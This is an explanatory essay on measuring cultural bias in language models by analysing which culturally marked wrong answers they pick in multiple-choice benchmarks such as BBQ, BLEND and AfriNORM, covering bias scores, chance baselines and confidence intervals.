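# Measuring cultural bias in language models by the wrong answers they choose

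## What accuracy leaves out of a multiple-choice test

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions from people all over the world, but much of their training text is Western. Researchers test the models' knowledge of other cultures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, very often in multiple-choice form. The result is usually one number, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Some recent benchmarks also include wrong answers that would be right, or at least expected, in another culture, and measure how often a model picks them. The aim is to find out whether a model's mistakes reflect a bias toward that other culture or only a lack of knowledge.

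A multiple-choice question has a correct answer and several wrong options, called distractors. Suppose the question is which traditional remedy people in Uganda would use for a patient with malaria. The correct answer is bitter leaf, a plant that *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists for fever and malaria in Uganda. An antimalarial tablet is a culturally marked distractor, because it would be correct in another identifiable tradition, Western medicine. Aloe vera is a local distractor, because African herbal medicine uses it, but for skin conditions.

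A doctor in Kampala might well prescribe the tablet, even if the test marks it wrong. "Correct" means only that the test writers consider an option right for a given culture, and people disagree about when culture should decide the answer. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, surveyed 348 professionals on whether a model's medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to local norms. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while doctors and language-technology researchers were divided.

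Nearly all language-model benchmarks use what *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) calls number-right scoring, which gives one point for the correct answer and nothing for any other. The paper tried six alternatives from educational testing on 31 models, including penalties for guessing and partial credit for ruling out wrong options. Several changed the models' ranking more than rewording the prompt did. But all six treat the wrong options as interchangeable. When the correct answer is bitter leaf, a model loses the same credit for choosing aloe vera as for choosing the tablet.

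An invented example shows how much accuracy can leave out. Two models take a 100-question test in which each question has one Western wrong answer and two local ones.

| Option chosen | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 60 |
| Western distractor | 34 | 14 |
| First local distractor | 3 | 13 |
| Second local distractor | 3 | 13 |

Both models score 60%, but Model A chose the Western option in 34 of its 40 errors, while Model B spread its 40 errors almost evenly across the three distractors, with 14 on the Western one. The marked-choice rate, which divides choices of the marked distractor (here, the Western option) by all responses, is 34% for Model A and 14% for Model B. The marked share of errors, which divides the same choices by wrong answers only, is 85% for Model A and 35% for Model B. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would put a third of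 its errors on the Western one. Model B's share is close to this chance share, and Model A's is far above it.

When a class does badly on a test, teachers also need to know whether the students share a misconception or are guessing. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, separate the two by measuring how evenly the wrong answers are spread. In a cultural test, it matters which wrong answers are chosen as well as how concentrated they are, so someone has to decide beforehand what each distractor stands for. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) assigns each of its 888 distractors to one type of misunderstanding.

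A model may choose a wrong answer for one of three reasons. It may lack the knowledge and guess, because nothing in its training connected bitter leaf with malaria. It may have a cultural preference, a tendency to choose one culture's answer that ignorance of the other's does not explain. Or it may show cultural confusion, choosing an answer from the right culture but mixing up that culture's concepts, as with the aloe vera. Accuracy cannot separate these because a wrong answer loses one point in each case. More text about Ugandan plants might correct ignorance or confusion but do nothing for a model that already has the facts and still answers with the tablet.

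The pattern of errors narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle on one. Blind guessing should produce errors like Model B's, and confusion should lead mostly to the local distractors. Preference would produce Model A's pattern, but so could ignorance. *TreeProbe* (2026), a test on Tibetan medicine, describes models that lack Tibetan medical knowledge as defaulting to biomedicine or Traditional Chinese Medicine. Such a model fills the gap with the most familiar answer. Before calling Model A's 34 Western choices a preference, one would also want evidence that it knew the right answers, for instance that it gives them when the questions are asked in another form.

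A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence of bias. Model B showed no preference for the Western option but chose it 14 times, and anyone who saw only one of those answers could mistake it for bias. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias in the Indian context, gives a clearer example. A model reads a short story about a man and a woman and answers "the man" when asked who behaved badly. This may reflect a stereotype. If the model also answers "the man" when asked who did not behave badly, the more likely cause is a general tendency to choose those words.

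### Earlier bias scores

BharatBBQ takes its method of asking each question both ways from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the American test it adapts. *BBQ* contains 58,492 questions about stereotypes current in the United States. Each question follows a short text about two people, and the options are the two people and some version of "unknown". In the ambiguous version the text does not give the answer, so "unknown" is correct, while the disambiguated version adds a passage that does.

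Parrish and colleagues wrote that accuracy misses the patterns among wrong answers, and they introduced a bias score to catch them. It starts from the answers that name a person, leaving out every "unknown", and takes the fraction that match the stereotype:

$$s = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{non-unknown}}}\right) - 1$$

The score is 1 if all those answers follow the stereotype, −1 if all go against it and 0 if they divide equally. Parrish and colleagues use this score unchanged for disambiguated texts, but for ambiguous texts they multiply it by the error rate, reasoning that biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. In an ambiguous text, every answer that names a person is an error, so the fraction inside the brackets is a marked share of errors, which would be one half by chance.

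The results are old, from models released between 2019 and 2021, but they show what the second number adds. When the models erred on ambiguous texts, their answers matched the stereotype 56% of the time for the least biased model, RoBERTa-Base, and about 77% for the most biased, UnifiedQA. When asked which of two students had a sloppy room, UnifiedQA chose the obese student in 80.1% of cases and never the other student. When asked who had the neat room, it chose the other student in 88.9% of cases and never the obese student. UnifiedQA also had identical accuracy on ambiguous questions about religion and about nationality, but most of its errors on religion followed the stereotype, while those on nationality were more evenly spread. This is the same pattern as in the invented example above.

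The ambiguous score is multiplied by the error rate, so it mixes how often a model commits to an answer with which way it leans when it does, as *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out. If a model names a person in 60% of ambiguous cases and follows the stereotype in three quarters of those, its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it is then trained to say "unknown" more often, so that it names a person in only 20% of cases, its score drops to 0.10 even though its lean hasn't changed. The marked-choice rate has the same weakness, which is a good reason to report it beside the marked share of errors.

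Some users of BBQ drop the bias score. UK Government BEIS's *BBQ*, a version for the government's evaluation software, lists accuracy as its measure. In a July 2025 run, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 76.6% of 3,680 questions correctly. That figure doesn't show how many of the other 860 or so answers matched a stereotype.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, turned from stereotypes to culture, and from answers to probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so one can compare two candidate words without having the model choose between them. Naous and colleagues took Arabic posts from Twitter/X, blanked out one item in each (a dish, a drink, a person's name) and compiled long lists of Arab and Western items that could fill the gap. Their Cultural Bias Score for a prompt $t$ compares each of $N$ Arab items $a_i$ with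 each of $M$ Western items $b_j$:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a_i, b_j) \text{ with } P(b_j \mid t) > P(a_i \mid t)}{\text{number of all pairs, } NM}$$

The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the Western item a higher probability. On 250 prompts whose wording pointed to an Arab setting, an ideal model would score close to 0. Models from 2023 averaged 40–60%, about the same as on prompts with no cultural cue.

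A score of 50% is what random guessing would give, so the comparison with neutral prompts suggests that the models were mostly failing to use the Arab context. Naous and colleagues read the result as a preference for Western items, but a model can fail to use the context without having that preference. For GPT-type models, the researchers could also supply only the words before the gap, so any cultural cue after it was lost. Comparing items in pairs also leaves no room for a neutral result, because every comparison counts toward one culture or the other. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to survey-style tests in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*.

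Nimo and colleagues took the score into medicine. Their dataset has more than 130 pairs of an African country and a herbal remedy. Each prompt $x$ in their set $D$ describes a health problem in an African setting and has two possible completions, a traditional remedy $a$ and an allopathic (Western) treatment $b$, which they assume to be equally effective. The score is the fraction of prompts on which the Western treatment has at least as high an average log-probability:

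$$\text{CBS} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } \log \hat{P}(b \mid x) \geq \log \hat{P}(a \mid x)}{\text{number of all prompts in } D}$$

Three medical models scored between about 0.73 and 0.80 with no examples or special instructions in the prompt. These scores are well above one half, so the models show a real lean that needs explaining.

### From probabilities to final choices

Nimo and colleagues also gave their models ordinary multiple-choice questions, with different results. Each question had four options: the right herb, a wrong herb, a Western treatment and a second, unsuitable Western treatment. When BioMistral-7B saw the options without a question, it chose them 26.4%, 25.8%, 22.8% and 24.8% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it saw the full case, it chose the right herb 49.5% of the time, the wrong herb 48.7%, and the two Western treatments 1.2% and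 0.7%.

Accuracy nearly doubled, and on accuracy alone one would credit the model with some knowledge of African medicine. Yet it divided its answers almost equally between the two herbs. It had worked out that the answer should be a herb and, as far as these numbers go, had no idea which. About 96% of its errors fell on the wrong herb, so the failure is cultural confusion, in a model whose probabilities had favoured the Western treatment 73% of the time. In the two largest models the wrong herb took 73% and 79% of the errors. (Two of the smaller models have identical figures in all four columns for the full case, probably a copying mistake, so it is safer to leave them out.)

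The two methods are hard to compare cleanly because their tasks differ. The multiple-choice questions specify a "traditional medicinal herbal plant", and a model can rule out the Western drugs from that wording alone. Still, a skew in a model's probabilities evidently may not appear in its answers. Parrish and colleagues had already given this as their reason for counting outputs. In their view, UnQover, an earlier bias dataset that compared likelihoods, did not separate biases that change a model's answers from those that don't.

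The probabilities also may not measure the model's answer. The usual shortcut is to read the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that for models trained to follow instructions, this heavily misrepresents the answer they go on to write, especially where a sensitive topic makes refusal likely. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documented an extreme case. Its prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to pick one of five numbers as a forecast of how many readers would answer correctly. In 118 of 120 trials, the most probable next token (the unit of text a model produces) from Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The five numbers together typically had about one quadrillionth of the probability. A program that looks only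 at those numbers rescales their probabilities and returns a normal-looking forecast.

The main reason may simply be that many companies do not release their models' probabilities. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test built on fables, these were available for GPT-4o but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models tested. Final choices are available for any model that can answer a question. This is partly why Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Cultural Bias Score of Nimo and colleagues to count final choices in *AfriNORM*, a test on Yorùbá norms.

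Counting choices loses some sensitivity. If models output their most probable answer, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 51% and the Western answer 49% looks the same as a model with no Western lean. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian version of BBQ, keeps log-probabilities for its ambiguous questions for this reason, and Parrish and colleagues accepted that UnQover would catch some biases that BBQ missed. Multiple choice also narrows the range of biases one can detect. Naous and colleagues could compare thousands of Arab and Western items, but a multiple-choice question has room for only two or three distractors, and a model can't show a lean toward a culture that none of them represents.

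## How culturally marked wrong answers are written

The people who write a test's wrong answers decide which biases it can find. The table gives an example of each main type of wrong answer. Most of the examples use answers that *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected from people in 16 countries and regions. The tea question comes from *PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a test of Persian culture, and the fencing option is invented.

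| Type | Question and correct answer | Distractor | What choosing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant outside culture | Street food in North Korea: tofu rice | Hot dogs, the top US answer | A lean toward American culture |
| Neighbouring culture | Street food in North Korea: tofu rice | Stir-fried rice cakes, the top South Korean answer | Treating two related cultures as one |
| Regional stereotype | A food question about West Java, Indonesia, with some other dish as the answer | Seblak, a famous dish from the region | Knowing one well-known fact about a place and little else |
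| Default option | Most popular indoor sport in Assam, India: ludo | Basketball, the top answer in the US, Mexico and Greece | Ignoring the place named in the question |
| Local distractor | Seeds that a Persian grandmother adds to tea: cardamom | Saffron | Cultural confusion |
| Unmarked control | Most popular indoor sport in Assam, India: ludo | Fencing | Guessing, or a fault in the question |

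The types overlap. Hot dogs are an American answer, but a model might also give them because it ignored the words "North Korea", which would make them a default option. Asking the same question without naming a country would help show which type they are. Seblak is a real West Javanese dish, so it could pass for a local distractor. It counts as a stereotype because GPT-4, an OpenAI model, often gave it as the answer to food questions about West Java, whatever the specific question. Myung and colleagues found this when they had people review the model's wrong answers.

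The unmarked control is there for comparison. If a model picks fencing as often as basketball, its basketball answers need no cultural explanation.

### Real answers from other countries

One way to find an answer that is wrong here and right elsewhere is to ask people elsewhere. For BLEND, local contributors wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, which the researchers turned into 500 templates with a gap for the name of the country. Usually five people from each country then answered each question, with up to three short answers apiece, and reviewers merged the variants and counted the votes. Myung and colleagues built the multiple-choice questions from these votes as follows:

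1. The correct answer is the one with the most votes in the country that the question is about.
2. Any answer with at least two votes in another country is a candidate for a wrong option.
3. GPT-4 compares each candidate with everything that people in the target country said. If the two mean the same, or one includes the other (as "fruit" includes "apple"), the candidate is out.
4. Three candidates join the correct answer, with no more than one from any country. If more than three are available, each combination of three makes a separate question.
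5. If fewer than three are available, GPT-4 makes up the number with real things that would not be an answer in any country. These fillers can serve as unmarked controls.

The third step rules out tacos, for example, as a wrong answer about the United States. All five Mexicans named them as a popular street food, which makes them a strong candidate, but one American named them too.

Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEND to 33 language-culture pairs for *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a public competition between language systems. Each multiple-choice question has four options from different countries, and the one with the most local votes counts as correct. They also had annotators read each finished question and flag it for removal if more than one option was right.

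Because every wrong option (apart from the fillers) comes from a known country, the errors can show whose customs a model puts in place of the right ones. This takes more than counting, since some countries supply far more options than others. For a target country $t$ and a source country $s$, a fairer measure is

$$R_{t,s} = \frac{\text{times the model chose the answer from } s \text{ in questions about } t}{\text{times that answer was an option in questions about } t}$$

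Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about North Korea, with three wrong options each, and makes 188 errors. The figures are invented.

| Source of the wrong option | Times offered | Times chosen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| South Korea | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All other countries | 2,200 | 88 | 4% |

The model chose more American wrong answers than South Korean ones in total, but it chose South Korean answers twice as often when they were available. South Korea supplied 200 of the 3,000 wrong options, so about 7% of the errors would be South Korean by chance, but 21% were. A full table would give these figures for every pair of countries.

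The correction matters most for places that share many answers. Myung and colleagues found the greatest overlap in answers between Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. Since the third step removes shared answers, the places in each pair should supply relatively few wrong options for each other, and raw counts would make confusion between them look rarer than it is.

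Confusion between neighboring cultures probably isn't rare. In the review of GPT-4's short answers about North Korea, most of the answers that took another country's point of view took South Korea's. The reviewers also marked 18% of the North Korean answers as unnatural for using words found only in the South. On Azerbaijan, many answers reflected other countries in the Caucasus, and some were in Turkish. A test with only Western distractors would not have detected these confusions.

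It is safer to count errors by template than by question, because one mistaken belief can produce several errors. If five foreign answers from five countries qualify for a question, they make ten combinations of three, and each answer appears in six of them. One mistaken belief about North Korean food could then produce six errors. Errors are also becoming scarce. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that a plain GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction averaged 92.7% on the newly added regions, with a low of 84.9% on Morocco. Seven errors in a hundred, spread over some thirty possible source countries, leave most cells of the table nearly empty. However, one team in the competition, Pinetree, sorted more than 5,000 errors into types of cultural misalignment, so large collections are possible when researchers pool their results.

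### Rules for plausible mistakes

Borrowed answers show where a mistake comes from but say little about the reasoning behind it. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues worked from the reasoning instead. Each of their 592 questions follows a short story that hints at something Persian without naming it, and the model has to say what it is. In one, a grandmother drops a few small, fragrant seeds into the teapot. The researchers gave two language models six rules for writing wrong answers:

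| Rule | Wrong answer for "cardamom" |
|---|---|
| Partly correct | Saffron |
| Likely misreading of the story | Rosewater |
| Detail from the story that does not answer the question | Samovar |
| Plausible, but without support in the story | Green tea |
| Mixed-up names or nouns | Grandfather |
| Too broad or too narrow | Spices |

The two models each wrote two options per rule, 24 in total. Native speakers narrowed these to twelve, then six, then the three that best suited the story, so an option as weak as "grandfather" would have had to pass all three rounds. The speakers could also write their own options if none were suitable.

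Partly correct options misled the models most. They accounted for 44% of GPT-4o's errors and 37% of those made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested. Across all 27 models, the share ranged from 28% to 49%. In another story, villagers by the sea dance to drums and a flute. The correct answer is Bandari music, from Iran's southern coast, but some models chose "traditional coastal dance". Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface details, here the sea and the dancing, and fail to put the clues together.

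That may be so, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are shares of errors that are not corrected for how many options each rule supplied. Annotators could keep more options from one rule than from another, so even random errors might often have landed on partly correct options. People who took the test were also told to choose the most precise option when several seemed partly right, whereas the prompt for the models only asked what one could infer from the text. This difference may explain some of the partly correct choices.

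The rules also do not specify which culture a wrong answer comes from. Saffron works as a local distractor because Persian cooks use it too, but the rule for partly correct answers does not require a local alternative. Another story ends with a mother burning espand, seeds that Iranians burn against the evil eye. In the partly correct option, she lights an incense stick, which someone looking for outside influence might count as a practice from another part of Asia. Measuring cultural bias with options like these would require a second label recording where each comes from.

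### Named misunderstandings

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, took their wrong answers from the ways people misunderstand each other across cultures. Their benchmark, SAGE, contains 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish, set in scenes such as a film discussion or a wedding. They put traps into 83% of the questions that have a fixed answer. Suppose someone from another culture has just explained what a butterfly stands for in a poem. Replies that fall into the main traps might be:

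- **Universalist trap:** "Doesn't a butterfly mean the same thing to everyone?"
- **Projection trap:** "Where I'm from it's a sad image, so the poem must be sad."
- **Analogy trap:** "So it's just like the dove in our culture."
- **Tone trap:** "Honestly, that sounds like superstition."

Only some of these wrong answers can reveal a cultural preference. The projection trap can, provided the question makes clear which culture the speaker comes from. The universalist reply implies that cultures don't differ, so choosing it doesn't favour any one of them. The tone trap tests manners as much as knowledge.

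Guo and colleagues report results by subject (metaphor, ethics, religion and so on), so the results don't show which traps worked, but they do bear on whether wrong answers come from ignorance or preference. GPT-4o averaged 41% on the Chinese items without help, 85% when the prompt included a one-sentence definition of the cultural concept, and 91% with a detailed explanation. Guo and colleagues infer that models often have the knowledge and fail to apply it. A definition would also help a model that lacked the knowledge, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations. But if the model had a strong preference for another culture's reading, most of its errors should have remained after a one-sentence definition, and most of them disappeared.

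A model may also be able to avoid the traps by always choosing the most courteous option. The templates for the options include an open, polite reply that asks the other person what the symbol means to them, which Guo and colleagues class as low-risk. Where that reply is the correct answer, a model could choose it without knowing what butterflies symbolize in either culture. The low scores suggest that the models of the time were not doing this consistently, but a newer model with more training in politeness might.

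### When a choice can be interpreted

A model's choice of a distractor can be evidence of cultural bias only if the distractor meets four conditions, each harder to ensure than it seems. The distractor must be wrong in the tested culture, belong to only one category, be as plausible as the other wrong options, and not stand out by its length or style.

A distractor has to be wrong, but a panel of five people cannot list everything that is true of a country. If one American in five would name tacos as a popular street food, a panel of five would fail to mention them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Tacos would then become a Mexican distractor, and the test would mark a model wrong for choosing a correct answer. The final check by annotators in the SemEval task guards against this. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* also advises avoiding questions to which different regions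 would give different valid answers.

An option can also belong to several cultures. When Myung and colleagues asked what families like to do with a child at weekends, "go to the park" got at least two votes in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Spain, Mexico and Azerbaijan. All five Algerians said hiking. If a model chose the park in a question about Algeria, that wouldn't show a bias toward any one country, so the park would work better as a default option. But a program that credited each option to the country with the most votes for it would record a bias toward Mexico.

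Labels for types of mistake have the same problem. In the Bandari story, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues classify "any type of Persian music" as an unrelated fact, though it looks clearly like an answer that is too broad. They also describe Bandari as Persian music, so the option is arguably not wrong.

A model's own judgement cannot determine whether a wrong answer is plausible, because finding the Western option more convincing may be the very bias the test is meant to measure. Test writers need an outside measure, and BLEND's vote counts offer a rough one. Tacos got five votes in Mexico and kebabs two in Britain, so a model might choose tacos more often because they are the better-known example, even if it has no bias toward Mexico. Comparing options with similar votes would reduce that effect. Guo and colleagues had native speakers check that their distractors were plausible, physicians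 wrote the options for TreeProbe, and AMAMMERE, a test of Ghanaian and US commonsense, uses survey ratings. Gali and colleagues had a language model write the default options in their Yorùbá test, which is cheaper but makes the results depend partly on what that model treats as normal.

Style is the easiest condition to overlook. One question in the Igbo test concerns a proverb about sharing resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. The Western distractor has resources "strictly divided into equal individual portions" for "absolute egalitarianism". Anyone used to multiple-choice tests would suspect "strictly" and "absolute", even without knowing Igbo. A model that rejects the option for its wording will look less Western than it is. Showing a model the options without the question, as Nimo and colleagues did, can reveal some of these giveaways.

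A question that assumes a practice the culture doesn't have is flawed even if its distractors are good. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* criticises BLEND for asking "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?" and how people there celebrate Halloween, when neither practice exists in these communities. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues make a similar complaint about Thanksgiving and Christmas questions for Iran. BLEND's design makes this problem likely, because a question from one country becomes a template for all 16. Northern Nigerians gave an average of 2.5 "I don't know" responses per question on holidays and leisure, compared with 0.9 in South Korea.

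A model that answers "turkey" to the Thanksgiving question shows at most that it failed to challenge the premise, which is a different fault from Western bias. The question had already introduced the American holiday, turkey is a sensible answer to what people eat at Thanksgiving, and there was no correct Nigerian answer to choose instead. A scorer would still record an American answer to a question about Nigeria, which would look like a clear case of Western bias.

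These two questions may never have reached BLEND's multiple-choice set. Myung and colleagues dropped any question that people in at least one country had marked as not applicable to their culture. But if the Nigerian annotators said only that they didn't know, a question would have been dropped only if more than three of them said so. A better question would ask what people in Northern Nigeria eat at Sallah, the local name for Eid, and offer turkey as one of the wrong answers. A model that chose turkey would then have chosen it over a Nigerian answer.

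## Turning chosen answers into a bias score: the Yorùbá norms test

Once a test has suitable wrong answers, researchers need a way to turn a model's choices into a number. AfriNORM is a good example because it is small enough to recount by hand. Gali and colleagues built it to cover norms and taboos, the rules about what people must or must not do. They argue that earlier tests such as BLEND mostly cover what people usually do. Getting a custom wrong is awkward, but breaking a taboo can cause deep offence or lead to exclusion.

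The pilot version has 65 questions about the Yorùbá, a people of south-western Nigeria and neighbouring countries. The topics include greetings, food, kingship, oaths, pregnancy and death. Each question exists in English and Yorùbá, and people corrected the machine translation from one to the other. The English version tests only knowledge of the culture, while the Yorùbá version also tests whether a model can read the scenario and options.

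In one question, Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters the room and does not greet him. The model has to identify Ade's obligation.

| Option | Answer in Ade's case | Where the option comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá norm (correct) | He must greet the elder at once, because a junior always greets first | Local experts |
| Default option | He may wait, because greetings go both ways and the person entering usually greets first | A chatbot's answer to the same question with all cultural cues removed |
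| Invented violation | He must not greet the elder until the elder acknowledges him | A blend of related scenarios from the same or a closely related culture, with made-up details |

The invented violation is a kind of local distractor, though the made-up details mean that it is only partly local.

Gali and colleagues mark each response 1 for the default, 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the invented violation. They then calculate two scores, the Universal Commonsense Bias Score (UCBS) and the Distractor Bias Score (DBS):

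$$\text{UCBS} = \frac{\text{default choices}}{\text{all responses}} \qquad \text{DBS} = \frac{\text{invented-violation choices}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Both are marked-choice rates. The three models tested were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. None of them is current. The table gives the published percentages and the number of answers each represents.

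| Model | Language | Correct | Default (UCBS) | Invented violation (DBS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 55 (85.94%) | 6 (9.23%) | 3 (4.69%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yorùbá | 34 (52.31%) | 6 (9.23%) | 25 (38.46%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 62 (95.38%) | 2 (3.08%) | 1 (1.54%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yorùbá | 58 (89.23%) | 2 (3.08%) | 5 (7.69%) |
| GPT-5 | English | 64 (98.46%) | 0 (0.00%) | 1 (1.54%) |
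| GPT-5 | Yorùbá | 58 (89.23%) | 1 (1.54%) | 6 (9.23%) |

All three models did worse in Yorùbá, but their UCBS barely changed. Gali and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from cultural confusion rather than a bias toward general answers.

### Two denominators

Llama chose the default six times in each language, so its UCBS is the same in both. But it made 9 errors in English and 31 in Yorùbá, so the default accounted for 67% of its English errors and only 19% of its Yorùbá errors.

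A simple identity connects the two measures:

$$\text{marked-choice rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{marked share of errors}$$

Llama's error rate rose from 14% in English to 48% in Yorùbá, while the default's share of errors fell from 67% to 19%. The two changes happened to offset each other, so Llama wrongly chose the default on about 9% of questions in both languages.

The marked-choice rate is the right measure of how often people will get the default answer. If users asked Llama questions like these, about one reply in eleven would be generic advice in either language. The marked share of errors is better for working out why a model fails, because making more mistakes doesn't by itself raise it. But it needs a reasonable number of errors. GPT-5 made one error in English, so its share could only have been 0% or 100%.

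A model can have a high marked-choice rate simply because it doesn't know the answers. A program that picked among AfriNORM's three options at random would have a UCBS of about 33%, more than three times Llama's, without favouring any of them. The name "bias score" could therefore mislead readers.

BBQ's score for ambiguous texts, a product of the same kind, doesn't distinguish a model that always answers "unknown" from one that errs equally often in each direction. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which uses this score on models compressed to run on less hardware, counts both kinds of model as unbiased.

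Averaging AfriNORM's 1s, 0s and −1s would give the same kind of score. Llama would get (6 − 3)/64 = 0.05 in English and (6 − 25)/65 = −0.29 in Yorùbá. The average would show the change that the UCBS misses, but it would be 0 both for a perfect model and for one that chose each wrong answer half the time, so Gali and colleagues were right to keep the two kinds of error separate.

### The chance share

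A share of 67% or 19% means little without knowing what a model with no lean would get. Diener and colleagues define random errors as errors spread equally over the distractors. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct and there are $d$ distractors, each distractor should attract $(1-p)/d$ of all answers. Among the errors alone, each should attract $1/d$. If $m$ of the $d$ distractors are marked, then

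$$\text{chance share} = \frac{m}{d}$$

One of the two wrong answers to each AfriNORM question is the default, so a model that chose wrong answers at random would pick the default in 50% of its errors on average. At that rate, Llama would have picked the default 4.5 times in English and 15.5 times in Yorùbá. It picked the default 6 times in each language.

Subtracting the expected number from the actual number corrects for chance. If the number of marked options varies from question to question, one adds up $m/d$ over the questions that the model got wrong:

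$$\text{excess} = \text{marked choices} - \sum_{\text{wrong answers } q} \frac{m_q}{d_q}$$

Llama's excess is +1.5 in English and −9.5 in Yorùbá. The unchanged UCBS thus hides a move from slightly more default choices than chance to far fewer. (Some researchers express the same comparison in log-odds.)

The rule assumes that a model with no lean would choose each distractor equally often. This is often false, and Nimo and colleagues' test on African herbal medicine shows how much that can matter. Two of their three distractors were Western treatments, so under the rule 67% of errors would be Western by chance. They also showed the models the options without the question, which gives each model its own baseline. In the table, an options-only error is any choice other than the herb that correctly answers the omitted question.

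| Model | Western share of errors, options only | Western share of errors, full case |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 65% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 35% | 27% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | 68% | 21% |

The simple rule is about right for BioMistral-7B and UltraMedicalLLM-70B, but not for OpenBioLLM-70B. Adding the case changed that model's choices little, from its own baseline of 35% to 27%. Given the options without a question, it already chose a herb 79% of the time. Compared with the chance share of 67%, the same 27% would look like a strong move away from Western medicine. Gali and colleagues did not run AfriNORM's options without the questions, so 50% is the only baseline available for their results.

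Errors do sometimes spread as evenly as the rule predicts. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, has three types of distractor. In Amharic, where the models' accuracy was close to chance, the three types accounted for 32.9%, 34.7% and 32.4% of the errors. In Arabic, when the models erred, they chose near-matches from another theme most often and options from a random group least often, as the designers intended.

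The baseline also has to fit the statistic. *ADAGE* measures how far models that get a question wrong agree on the same wrong answer, and compares this with the 33% expected from an even spread over three distractors. Agreement in Amharic was above 50%, which the paper presents as a sign of shared weaknesses. However, the calculation always uses the most popular wrong answer, whichever that is. If five models chose among three distractors at random, the most popular one would get 56% of the choices on average. The figure would approach 33% only with a very large number of models.

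### Replies without a readable answer

Llama's English accuracy and DBS correspond to 55 and 3 answers out of 64, but its UCBS corresponds to 6 out of 65, so the three percentages add up to 99.86%. Probably one reply contained no readable answer and was excluded from the accuracy and DBS calculations but not from the UCBS calculation. The effect is small here, since 6 out of 64 is 9.38% and 6 out of 65 is 9.23%, but with more unreadable replies the choice of denominator can change the conclusion.

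Researchers handle such replies in different ways. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test on early reading instruction, first has a language model try to identify the intended answer, then leaves out any replies that remain unclear and reports how many there were. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, scores unclear replies as zero. Its first scoring program accepted only letters inside a particular tag, but after examining how the models formatted their replies, the researchers added a more lenient version and calculated both scores. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with real ones, leaves out invalid replies but also reports results that count them as failures, because they may not be missing at random. A model might break the required format mostly on questions it finds hard.

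Reporting both versions works well for accuracy. For the marked share of errors, an unreadable reply should not count as an error, because the model did not choose a distractor. Suppose a model gives 40 correct answers, 5 defaults, 10 invented violations and 10 unreadable replies. The default makes up 5 of the 15 readable errors, or 33%. Counting the unreadable replies as errors lowers that share to 5 of 25, or 20%, although the model's choices are the same. The 20% also cannot be compared with a chance share of 50%, which assumes that every error is a choice between the two distractors.

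The marked-choice rate is better given as a range. In the same example, the default rate would be 8% (5 out of 65) if none of the unreadable replies were meant as the default, and 23% (15 out of 65) if all of them were.

### What 65 questions can establish

There were only six default choices, and the usual margin of error relies on a normal approximation that works badly for counts this small. For Gemini's 2 out of 65, it gives a range from −1% to 7%. For GPT-5's 0 out of 65, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that GPT-5 would never choose a default. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tried the method on simulated tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

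They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals, because many of the rates it reports are close to zero. For $x$ choices in $n$ responses, with $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

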